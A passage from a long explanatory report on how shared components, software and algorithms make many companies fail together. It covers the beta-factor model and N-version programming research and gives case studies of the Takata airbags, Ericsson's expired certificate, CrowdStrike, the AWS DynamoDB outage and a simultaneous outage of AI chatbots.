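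Following custom is not a complete defence, however. In the classic case, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receiver. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios at the time, so the owner could say that it had followed common practice.

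The federal appeals court in New York ruled against the tugs' owner in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that courts must decide for themselves what safety requires. A radio was cheap and would have prevented the loss, so the tugs were unseaworthy without one. By the same reasoning, a company today cannot excuse a dangerous component merely by showing that all its competitors buy the same one.

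Like the boiler code, several of the first federal car standards turned existing industry practice into law. They came largely from documents the Society of Automotive Engineers had already published. The seat standard, for example, mostly repeated a recommended practice from 1963, and its only substantial change to American cars was a lock to stop folding seat backs from tipping forward. Regulators who copy common practice can act quickly and keep the slowest companies from falling further behind, but they do little to push the others ahead.

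A practice can also spread widely without a measurable safety benefit. Almost all new cars have rear-window defoggers, though no federal standard requires them. NHTSA found no statistically significant reduction in crashes involving cars reversing or changing lanes in bad weather when it studied the defoggers' effect.

### When a shared design holds safety back

American manufacturers had put lap belts in the back seats of all their cars by 1967, and federal rules then required a belt there but not a shoulder strap. Twenty years later, 90% of new cars still had only lap belts in the outer rear seats, although Volvo had been selling three-point belts, which include a shoulder strap, since 1959. Rear lap belts in cars cut deaths by 32% overall, but they had no net benefit in frontal crashes, because people wearing them suffered life-threatening abdominal injuries three times as often as unbelted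 passengers. Three-point belts became compulsory in the outer rear seats in December 1989.

Companies can exceed a minimum requirement. Carmakers kept Bohlin's basic design but improved it with belts that tighten and yield. Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 phone in 2023, and Samsung matched this for its leading model a few months later. The 2018 contract required only two years. These improvements gave manufacturers something to advertise or better results in published crash tests. Companies have less reason to exceed a shared standard when customers cannot see the difference.

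Licensing can also weaken a company's own knowledge of safety. Daimler-Benz engineers helped develop stability control, but a manufacturer that later bought the finished system needed to learn much less about how it worked. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm needs its own research experience to judge and use outside knowledge. If so, a company that stops doing research may become less able to choose between suppliers or question what they tell it.

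Companies can avoid this loss, but doing so costs money. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, in *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), studied aircraft-engine makers that bought their electronic control systems from specialists. The engine makers still employed engineers who understood those systems, because they had to fit the systems to engines whose other parts were changing at different speeds. A small business that rents its software from Microsoft gets better protection than it could have designed for itself, but it is unlikely to employ anyone with comparable expertise, so it may have nobody who would notice if the default were wrong.

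## How sharing a component changes the odds of failing together

When many companies rely on one supplier's part or default setting, a single mistake in it can make all their products fail at once. Nuclear engineers have a simple way to estimate how much sharing a component changes the odds of failing together.

### Two units with a shared cause

Suppose a power station has two pumps, either of which could do the job alone, and each fails with probability Q when needed. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β (beta) of those failures comes from a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flaw in their common design. The remaining failures happen separately. The probability of losing both pumps is then about

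βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

If Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, each pump fails about 1,000 times in a million occasions when the station needs a pump. In 100 of these failures, the shared cause disables both pumps. Each pump's other 900 failures have separate causes and coincide less than once on average. The station therefore loses both pumps about 101 times, compared with once if the pumps were independent. A shared cause behind a tenth of each pump's failures makes a double failure about 100 times as likely.

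Adding a third pump of the same design barely helps, because the shared cause would still disable all three on 100 occasions. Making every pump ten times more reliable cuts double failures tenfold, whereas it would cut them a hundredfold if the pumps failed independently.

The value of β depends on the technology. Two pumps of the same design wear out at different times, so many of their failures are separate. Two copies of a program do not wear out, and they respond to the same input in the same way, so β can be close to 1. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes several backup computers that failed for this reason. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for the program to handle, which shut down the backup unit and then the main one, and the launch failed. Britain's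 air traffic control service had a standby server, but it ran the same faulty software as the main server and both shut down, which affected up to 1,900 flights.

A long safety record does not rule out a shared failure. In June 2020, all three main flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The same software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without anyone reporting this problem.

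Customers can lose the protection of having two suppliers, without knowing it, when both suppliers depend on the same component. A hospital might buy its main records system from one company and its backup from another, but if both companies rent the same cloud service, one outage could stop both systems.

### Many licensees

With more than two companies, it helps to look at the total number of failures. Suppose each of N licensees has a probability p of a serious failure in any year. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures per year is Np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly total swings around that average, is

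Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The table shows the results for 100 licensees that each have a 1% chance of failing. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures per year | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 9.9 |

Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If their failures are independent, about 37 years in 100 pass without a failure, and ten or more companies fail in the same year about once in 13 million years. If the correlation between their failures is 1, no company fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 fail in the other year. A correlation of 0.1 makes the variance in the number of failures per year about 11 times as large as it would be if the companies were independent, because 100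 companies form 4,950 pairs and each pair's correlation adds to the variance.

A monoculture can therefore look much safer than a diverse industry for a long time. In this example, it has about a 60% chance of going 50 years without a failure, while 100 independent companies would almost certainly have dozens of failures in that time.

### When a shared component is still the better choice

Whether the wider swings matter depends on how the harm adds up. A driver whose airbag explodes is not hurt any worse because other drivers' airbags exploded too. When the total harm is just the sum of the separate harms, a shared component is better if it fails less often than the components the companies would have built themselves.

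Other failures do more harm when they happen together. A hospital that loses its records system can send patients to other hospitals in the city, unless they all lose theirs on the same day. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten at once do as much harm as 100 spread over different years. For the 100 companies above, the expected harm is about 2 units a year if they fail independently and 100 if they always fail together. To offset this difference, the shared component would have to be about 50 times safer, failing in 0.02% of years instead of 1%. For comparison, the 80% fall in break-ins that Microsoft reported for its security defaults is a fivefold improvement.

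The requirement is even stricter when one product is supposed to back up another. Two independent products that each fail 1% of the time both fail 0.01% of the time, so a single component inside both would have to fail 100 times less often than either product to match that rate.

### Why separate development does not guarantee independence

The obvious way to avoid shared failures is for each company to develop its own version of a component. Software engineers have tried this within single systems since the late 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

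Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had passed several million tests.

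Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been about 127 such cases, and probably none with three or more failures. Instead, at least three programs failed together in 704 cases, including two cases in which eight failed.

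The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs, often from different universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

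This was one small problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce these shared failures. Larger differences may help more. A 2006 study of over 36,000 programs from a programming website, cited by Ashmore and colleagues, found that using different programming languages made the mistakes more varied.

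*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs written independently can still fail together: some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, but each of the remaining inputs would cause a tenth of all the programs people might write to fail. A program chosen at random then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs. They actually fail together on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%, which is 100 times as often. This is the same factor as in the pump example, although the two programs share no component.

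In general, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty between inputs. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

Multiple versions can still be worth having. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, a vote among five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. If more than half of programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. Eckhardt and Lee chose these patterns of difficulty for illustration because they had almost no measurements.

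Testing also affects whether versions fail independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. For example, if every team runs the same tests, they will all remove the same easy faults and miss the same obscure ones.

Engineers can also use different versions of a program to detect faults instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. This method is useful where stopping is safe, but it can't detect a mistake that both programs make.

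Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much to write as one. AI has made programs much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But if the same AI model writes every version, they may all fail on inputs that are hard for that model.

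### When someone is looking for the flaw

The inputs in these calculations occur by chance, but an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures. A flaw in a widely used program is especially valuable to an attacker because the same attack works on every user. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, based this security case against monoculture on a comparison with farming. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) gives the example of a 1970 blight that destroyed more than 15% of the corn in North America, in a year when more than 70% of American farmers grew the same high-yield variety.

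Rosenzweig thinks the risk is manageable for most organisations, which save money by running one system and training staff to use it. But he argues that defence agencies should buy from more than one supplier. He discloses that his consulting firm has had clients with an interest in such purchases.

*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) raises two objections to relying on diversity. A healthy crop may include hundreds of varieties, but a company can realistically run only two or three systems, which is little better than one. A network with two systems also gives attackers two possible ways in.

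Suppose a mixed network runs two systems, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. A thief who needs only one way in succeeds about 2% of the time, twice as often as against a network that runs a single system. A saboteur who wants to shut down everything needs a flaw in both systems and succeeds only 0.01% of the time. Diversity within a network therefore makes theft more likely but a total shutdown less likely. Diversity between companies has a smaller downside, because a flaw in one company's system does not let attackers into another's unless the two are connected.

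Companies that share a program may still get some of the benefits of diversity. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argue that the usual warnings about software monocultures oversimplify, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Automated diversity means using a computer to vary each copy of a program, for example by storing its data in different places in memory, so that an attack designed for one copy fails on another. This makes attacks harder but does not correct mistakes in the program's logic, so two copies of the Ariane software with different memory layouts would still have failed on the same number.

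### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a component can do harm even when nothing breaks. Their model has two employers, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each employer can rank the candidates using its own judgement or buy a ranking from a more accurate algorithm. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both buy a ranking, they get the same one.

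Two employers are hiring from three candidates, two good and one unsuitable. Each employer's own judgement ranks the unsuitable candidate first 10% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 60% of the time. The algorithm is somewhat better, with rates of 8.2%, 24.6% and 67.2%. The two employers' judgements are independent, and neither they nor the algorithm favour one good candidate over the other. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring a good candidate.

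| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own judgement | 83.75% | 83.53% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 86.68% | 83.60% |

An employer does better with the algorithm whatever the rival does, so both buy it. Each then has an 83.60% chance of hiring well, slightly lower than if both had relied on their own judgement. The loss falls on whoever chooses second, because that employer gets the algorithm's second choice. When the algorithm overrates the unsuitable candidate, it usually ranks them second. If the employers use their own judgement, the second one assesses the candidates independently. For the same reason, a committee hiring two people may do better if it meets again to re-rank the candidates before making the second choice.

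The loss in this example is tiny, and those Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are modest. In one case with two employers, sharing lowered the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another with three employers, it lowered the average from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another it can help when there are 15 candidates. The theorem shows that such losses are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common.

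### The case for monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which responds to the fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, they point out, ten will be left without one whether employers use one algorithm or 90. Employers that share a ranking cannot all hire the person at the top, so most have to go further down the list. But when employers use different algorithms, someone whom every employer ranks second can end up without a job.

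A diverse market does not necessarily spread bad luck more evenly over time either. Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates. One ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both reverse their rankings the next year, B still misses out. If the employers shared a ranking, whoever came last would miss out, so a change in who came last would always change who was out of work.

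This is a strong argument about jobs and university places, because their number is roughly fixed. It does not apply to most safety failures, because nothing fixes how many airbags can explode or how many patients can get a wrong dose from a medical chatbot. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

Their second argument does apply more widely. A monoculture can combine the knowledge of a diverse market if its single algorithm is an ensemble, meaning one that merges the results of many others. They simulated a job market with 1,000 candidates in which employers could only estimate how good each one was. The hires were worst when all employers shared one estimate, better when each employer had its own, and best when they all shared the average of those separate estimates. Averaging works because independent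 errors partly cancel out. Each estimate in the simulation had a typical error of 0.5, so the average of 25 would have a typical error of 0.1.

An ensemble needs separate opinions, but a monoculture may remove the reason to produce them. Hedden and Raghavan concede that consulting every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Averaging also does not remove errors that everyone shares, such as overrating attractive candidates. But those errors weaken a diverse market too, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave.

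Perhaps the most compelling objection, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, is that a single shared system may learn less. If a few recruiters happen to ignore a candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that person to anyone, so its mistake is never discovered. If there are several platforms, another might still show the candidate to recruiters. In their simulations, separate systems identified the best options more often than an ordinary shared one. They reply that large platforms already experiment with options that look second-best, and that an ensemble again performed well in a simulated job market.

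A recent theorem limits how much companies can lose by choosing to share. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the original theorem), Sinanaj and Tardos extended the hiring model to any number of employers and sources of advice. They proved that when no employer can gain by switching sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half the maximum achievable with the available sources.

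The proof starts with the people employers would have hired under the best arrangement. If rivals have already hired many of them, their value still counts towards the total. If many are still available, an employer could switch sources and expect to do at least as well as by hiring one of them. Since nobody gains by switching, employers must already be doing about that well. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without some limit on how badly sources violate this assumption, the loss has no upper bound.

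Kleinberg and colleagues describe the result as reassuring, but a guarantee of half still allows a large loss. The theorem also compares employers' choices only with the sources available to them, so it excludes any loss from independent sources going out of business because everyone bought the same algorithm.

### Getting different models from the same data

Companies that want independent AI models often have to train them on the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold ask when models trained this way can still be independent. They imagine several lenders, each with its own model, and calculate the chance that every model wrongly rejects the same applicant. That chance depends on where the models' mistakes come from.

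Some mistakes come from gaps in the data. Suppose one in 1,000 people belongs to a particular group of good borrowers. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If it contains nobody, lenders who use the sample will have no evidence that these people repay their loans, however many models they train. Only more data lowers that chance, which falls to 0.7% with 5,000 records. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold proved that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data. Cutting the chance of a shared failure from 1% to 0.01% takes roughly twice as much data.

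Other mistakes come from chance in training, such as the order of the examples. Training separate models on the same data does make them less likely to share these mistakes. If 10% of training runs produce a model that misjudges a particular applicant, three models trained separately will all misjudge that applicant only 0.1% of the time.

One way to ensure that mistakes are mostly of this second kind is to use what computer scientists call a replicable method. If such a method makes the same random choices again, it nearly always gives the same answer about a person, even with a new sample of data. Most of its mistakes must therefore come from the random choices, and fresh choices give a fresh chance of being right. Let q be the probability that one model misjudges the applicant and ρ now stand for the probability that a new sample changes the answer. If q is less than a half, the chance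 that k models all fail is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for a proportion of at least 1 − √ρ of samples. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, five models will all misjudge the applicant at most 0.03% of the time, for at least nine samples in ten.

Replicable methods need a lot of data, so a few lenders would usually do better to split the data among themselves. Each model then learns from fewer examples and may be less accurate, but the models' mistakes about any one applicant are independent. This could be worthwhile when being rejected by every lender does much more harm than being rejected by one.

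Sharing a foundation model is another reason companies' products may make the same mistakes, even if each company fine-tunes it separately. Suppose half of all possible foundation models lead to products that misjudge a certain person 20% of the time, and the other half lead to products that never do. Five products built on separately trained foundation models would all misjudge that person about once in 100,000 cases. Five products built on the same model would all misjudge them 16 times as often. Real foundation models may differ less than this because developers train them on overlapping data. A company that switches to another developer's model may then gain less independence than it expects.

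## Shared failures in cars, phone networks and cloud services

A fault in a shared component can stay hidden for years before something sets it off. Heat and humidity slowly made Takata's airbag inflators dangerous. Ericsson's telephone software failed on a particular date, a new file crashed computers that ran CrowdStrike's security program, and an unlucky sequence of events cut customers off from an Amazon database. Each fault reached many companies through a supply contract or subscription, but the time they had to react varied widely.

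### A latent defect: Takata's airbag inflators

An airbag inflator is a steel canister of solid fuel, called propellant, that burns in a crash and fills the airbag with gas. Around 2000, Takata replaced tetrazole with ammonium nitrate as the main ingredient of its propellant. According to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, the new propellant allowed smaller and cheaper inflators that gave off less toxic fumes.

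Ammonium nitrate propellant in airbag inflators can decay in hot, humid climates. Over several years, moisture seeps in, and repeated heating and cooling help make the propellant more porous. Porous propellant burns too fast because the flame reaches more of it at once. The pressure can then burst the canister and drive metal fragments through the bag into the driver or passenger. New inflators usually work properly, so a test of new parts would miss the problem unless it simulated years of hot, humid weather.

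The first known rupture of a Takata airbag inflator happened in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003. Takata concluded that the inflator contained too much propellant and called the case an isolated event. The next year another ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama, and Honda says Takata assured it that this was an anomaly. In 2007 inflators ruptured in three Honda Civics. All three had been assembled within about two weeks in 2000, so Takata suspected that two manufacturing processes had let moisture into the propellant during that period. In November 2008 Honda recalled 3,940 cars.

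Ruptures kept occurring outside the suspect batches. Honda recalled about 440,000 more cars in 2009 and widened the recall again in 2010 and 2011. Takata kept finding new manufacturing faults to explain the ruptures, such as a machine that had pressed the propellant too loosely. Its factories did have serious quality problems. In 2002 its plant in Monclova, Mexico, recorded 60 to 80 defects per million inflators, at least six times the company's own limit. Bad batches were therefore a believable explanation, which probably made it harder to notice that well-made inflators could decay too.

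For years, the defect in Takata's airbag inflators appeared to be limited to Honda cars. Takata told the road safety agency NHTSA in 2010 that no other car maker had received the same or substantially similar inflators, and NHTSA closed its first inquiry that May. In 2013, Takata reported a possible defect in passenger-side inflators in cars from six manufacturers.

In June 2014, NHTSA opened a new investigation into six ruptured Takata airbag inflators: two in Toyotas and one each in a Honda, a Mazda, a Nissan and a Dodge. All six had ruptured in Florida or Puerto Rico, which together have about 7% of the population of the United States and its territories. If climate made no difference, the chance that all six would come from those two places was less than one in a million. No car maker could find this pattern in its own records, because none had more than two of the cases. Takata, which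 supplied all five companies, was better placed to find it, and so was a regulator that collected complaints about every make.

In December 2014 ten car makers formed a group to find out for themselves why Takata's air bag inflators were rupturing, and they later hired the aerospace company Orbital ATK to test them. The group reported in 2016 that three things together caused the ruptures: ammonium nitrate without a drying agent, an inflator that let moisture in, and long exposure to heat and humidity. NHTSA also blamed heat and humidity, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Box 6-C Air Bag Recall* (2017). In May 2016 NHTSA extended the recall by 35 to 40 million inflators, to cover every Takata ammonium nitrate inflator without a drying agent.

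By then garages had already fitted many replacement inflators from Takata that also used ammonium nitrate. These replacements delayed the danger, but they could decay as well. In June 2015 Honda recalled about 5.1 million vehicles for their driver-side inflators, including replacements that dealers had fitted in earlier recalls. Car makers had few other suppliers, since only two other companies, Autoliv and TRW, made airbags on a similar scale. The shared defect made the shortage worse, because all the car makers needed millions of new parts at the same time.

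NHTSA dealt with the shortage by scheduling the riskiest cars first, and the risk depended heavily on age. Fortune's *The U.S. Government Is Calling for Immediate Repairs of These Recalled Honda Vehicles* (2016) reports that the inflators in about 313,000 Hondas and Acuras from model years 2001 to 2003 had up to a 50% chance of rupturing in tests. NHTSA urged the owners to stop driving these cars.

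By October 2016 dealers had repaired nearly 11.4 million of the 28.8 million airbags in the first recalls, or 40%. A year later, 25 million out of 43 million still needed replacement, according to Claims Journal's *Unrepaired Takata Airbags Remain in Two-Thirds of U.S. Vehicles* (2017). NHTSA reported that by January 2021 car makers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of 67 million inflators, or 75%. Dealership Guy, a news site for car dealers, cites CARFAX data showing that more than 4.8 million American vehicles still had the defective inflators in 2026, down from 6 million two years earlier. At that pace it would take another eight years to reach zero.

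Many of the remaining unrepaired cars are old, and car makers have trouble finding their owners. Two manufacturers told NHTSA that when they traced a new address for a car, it had a new owner 73% of the time. Letters from state motor vehicle departments worked well, and repairs rose by an average of 219% after they went out. Some car makers now warn people not to drive unrepaired cars. According to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning* (2026), in February 2026 the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles gave this warning for all its unrepaired vehicles.

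Exploding Takata air bag inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and allegedly injured at least 400, according to NHTSA figures cited by BTW Media (2026). Twenty of those deaths were in Hondas and Acuras (Claims Journal, *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009*, 2024). Carrier Management (2024) counted more than 100 million recalled inflators and more than 30 deaths worldwide, but BTW Media found no authoritative global total.

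A different propellant would have prevented the disaster. A drying agent might also have prevented it, which is presumably why the 2016 recall excluded inflators that had one. Tests on old inflators could have revealed the danger earlier. Two former employees told the *New York Times* that Takata secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapyards in 2004, that two of them cracked, and that executives ordered technicians to delete the data. Takata told the Senate Commerce Committee that it tested no inflators from scrapyards that year. By either account, the car makers received no scrapyard test results in 2004.

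### A timed trigger: Ericsson's expired certificate

Takata's customers had years of scattered warnings, but customers of the Swedish telecom equipment maker Ericsson had no warning at all. Yet anyone who knew about the fault in Ericsson's equipment could have predicted the minute it would cause a failure.

At 4:30 am British time on 6 December 2018, a security certificate (a digital credential with an expiry date) expired. It was built into Ericsson software that tracks where phones are and connects them to a mobile network. In *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), published that day, Ericsson named the expired certificate as the main cause of disturbances in several countries, all on networks using one of two versions of the software.

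O2, a British mobile operator, lost its data services at 4:30 am, and at times its customers could not make calls or receive messages either. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected 25 million direct customers. It also affected customers of brands that rent capacity on O2's network, such as Tesco Mobile and giffgaff. O2 assembled its emergency team within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix. It then restored service in stages, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again.

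In Japan, SoftBank's network failed nine minutes after the certificate expired. According to the company's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), the software stopped working properly on all the Ericsson packet switches, which direct mobile data, at SoftBank's centres in Tokyo and Osaka. The software had been running for nine months. Ericsson told SoftBank that the networks of operators in 11 countries with the same equipment had failed at the same time.

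SoftBank's slides for Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications show two centres that back each other up. Both used the same software, so neither could take over. In the beta-factor model, β was close to 1 for this fault. The slides also show that the trouble spread beyond the faulty switches, because phones that lost 4G tried to use the older 3G network, which became so crowded that its own customers had difficulty getting through.

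The outage affected about 30.6 million SoftBank lines for 4 hours and 25 minutes. Engineers took more than two hours to trace the problem to the switches, then restored service by installing an older version of the software. SoftBank recovered much faster than O2, but this does not prove that O2 was slow, because the two companies' networks differed. BTW Media notes that their designs are not fully public.

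Ericsson could have prevented the outage by renewing the certificate. It would probably also have found the problem if it had tested the software with the clock set past the expiry date. Its customers had much less chance of doing either. SoftBank said it could not inspect the expiry date, and Ofcom found that nobody had told O2 about the certificate. Ofcom considered O2's testing robust, though not designed to find this kind of error, and concluded that O2 had not broken its obligations.

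Ofcom now expects operators to ask their suppliers how they manage certificates. That should prevent some repeats of this failure, but operators can ask only about the kinds of hidden fault they have thought of.

### A pushed update: CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike sells companies software to detect attacks on their computers. On Windows, part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike sends the software small files describing the latest methods of attack, so it can recognise them without a new version of the program.

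CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 to a mistake made that February, when the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the early files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to look it up. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value there. When the program tried to read the 21st input, it read memory past the end of the 20-item list and crashed Windows.

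Several checks on CrowdStrike's software missed the fault. The company ran 12 automated test cases, but they all accepted any value for the 21st item. A separate program checked each new file before release, but its calculations relied on all 21 items being available. Microsoft's certification programme tested every new version of the software for Windows, but only with the files that existed at the time, so it could not have covered a file written months later.

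Most of these seemingly independent checks missed the error because they either never used the 21st item or were built on the assumption that it existed. Knight and Leveson's students had similarly made some of the same mistakes in programs they wrote separately. A fifth or sixth check built on the same assumption would have added little.

The faulty CrowdStrike file disabled over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the affected machines included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Organisations with a lot to lose are especially likely to buy advanced security software, so its failures do more damage than its market share would suggest.

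CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing on restart before they could download a correction. Staff often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back in contact with CrowdStrike.

Any of several simple measures would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and it now tests every item with specific values. It also lets customers decide when to receive new files, and it sends each file to a small group of machines first, which would have limited the damage even if no test had caught the error.

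### Loss of a central service: Amazon's missing addresses

Customers can lose access to a hosted service even when their own computers are working properly. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had such a failure at its data centres in Northern Virginia, starting at 2:48 am Eastern time on 20 October 2025.

The first service to fail was a database called DynamoDB. Other programs find it by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. These machines change constantly, so AWS updates the addresses automatically. One program draws up plans listing the machines to use. Three others, which work independently in case one of them breaks down, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of these three deleted every address:

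1. One program ran into unusual delays while it was putting an old plan into effect.
2. A second program put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The delayed program then replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that was before the delay.
4. The second program began deleting outdated plans, including the old one that was now in use, and all the addresses went with it.

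AWS ran three copies of this program for reliability, but the failure was possible only because more than one copy was running. The system could not repair itself afterwards. Engineers found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

The outage continued after the DynamoDB database came back. The system that starts new virtual servers has to check in regularly with each physical machine, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. Many machines had dropped off the system's list of available ones. Once the database was back, the system tried to restore them all, but this took so long that attempts expired before finishing and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

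Network settings then reached new servers late, so automatic health checks failed on working equipment and the system took it out of service. AWS gives 2:20 pm as the end of the event, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, although the database had been unavailable for less than three hours. Some customers of its data-analysis service, Redshift, had to wait until the next morning for service to return.

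*A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the monitoring service Downdetector received more than 17 million complaints about 3,500 organisations. Snapchat and the game platform Roblox were among the most reported services. The messaging app Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Signal's users had no contract with Amazon and may not have known that the app depended on Amazon.

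Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and companies that kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though the copies were slow to receive updates. But a separate defect made Redshift in every region send some requests to Northern Virginia to check users' permissions, so customers on other continents could not run queries with certain login details. The website where customers report problems switched to another region as planned, but it then turned legitimate users away because an account system was returning invalid data.

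The original failure would not have happened if the delayed program had rechecked its plan just before using it, or if the system had refused to delete a plan that was in use. AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much equipment a health check can remove at once and to test how its server system recovers, because most of the lost time came after the first repair.

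### Three AI services on the same morning

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, according to Downdetector. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages of AI services are common but that it was unusual for all three to fail together. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage. Nobody had identified a common cause when Walker's report appeared. A shared supplier would be an obvious possibility, since competing companies run the three services, but the timing alone cannot establish a common cause.

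All three services could plausibly have outages in the same hour by coincidence, depending on what counts as an outage. If each service were down for 1% of all hours, independently of the others, all three would be down in the same hour about once in 114 years. If each had at least some trouble in 5% of hours, this would happen about once every 11 months. Coincidences should be somewhat more frequent than that, because problems are more likely at busy times of day, which are much the same for all three services.

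The services might also have affected one another without sharing any component. When one chatbot fails, some of its users turn to another, which may lack the capacity for them, as SoftBank's 3G network did. Company records of exactly when each service failed and how much traffic it was receiving could distinguish this explanation from a fault at a common supplier. If displaced users caused the later failures, the services would have failed one after another, with traffic rising before each later failure.

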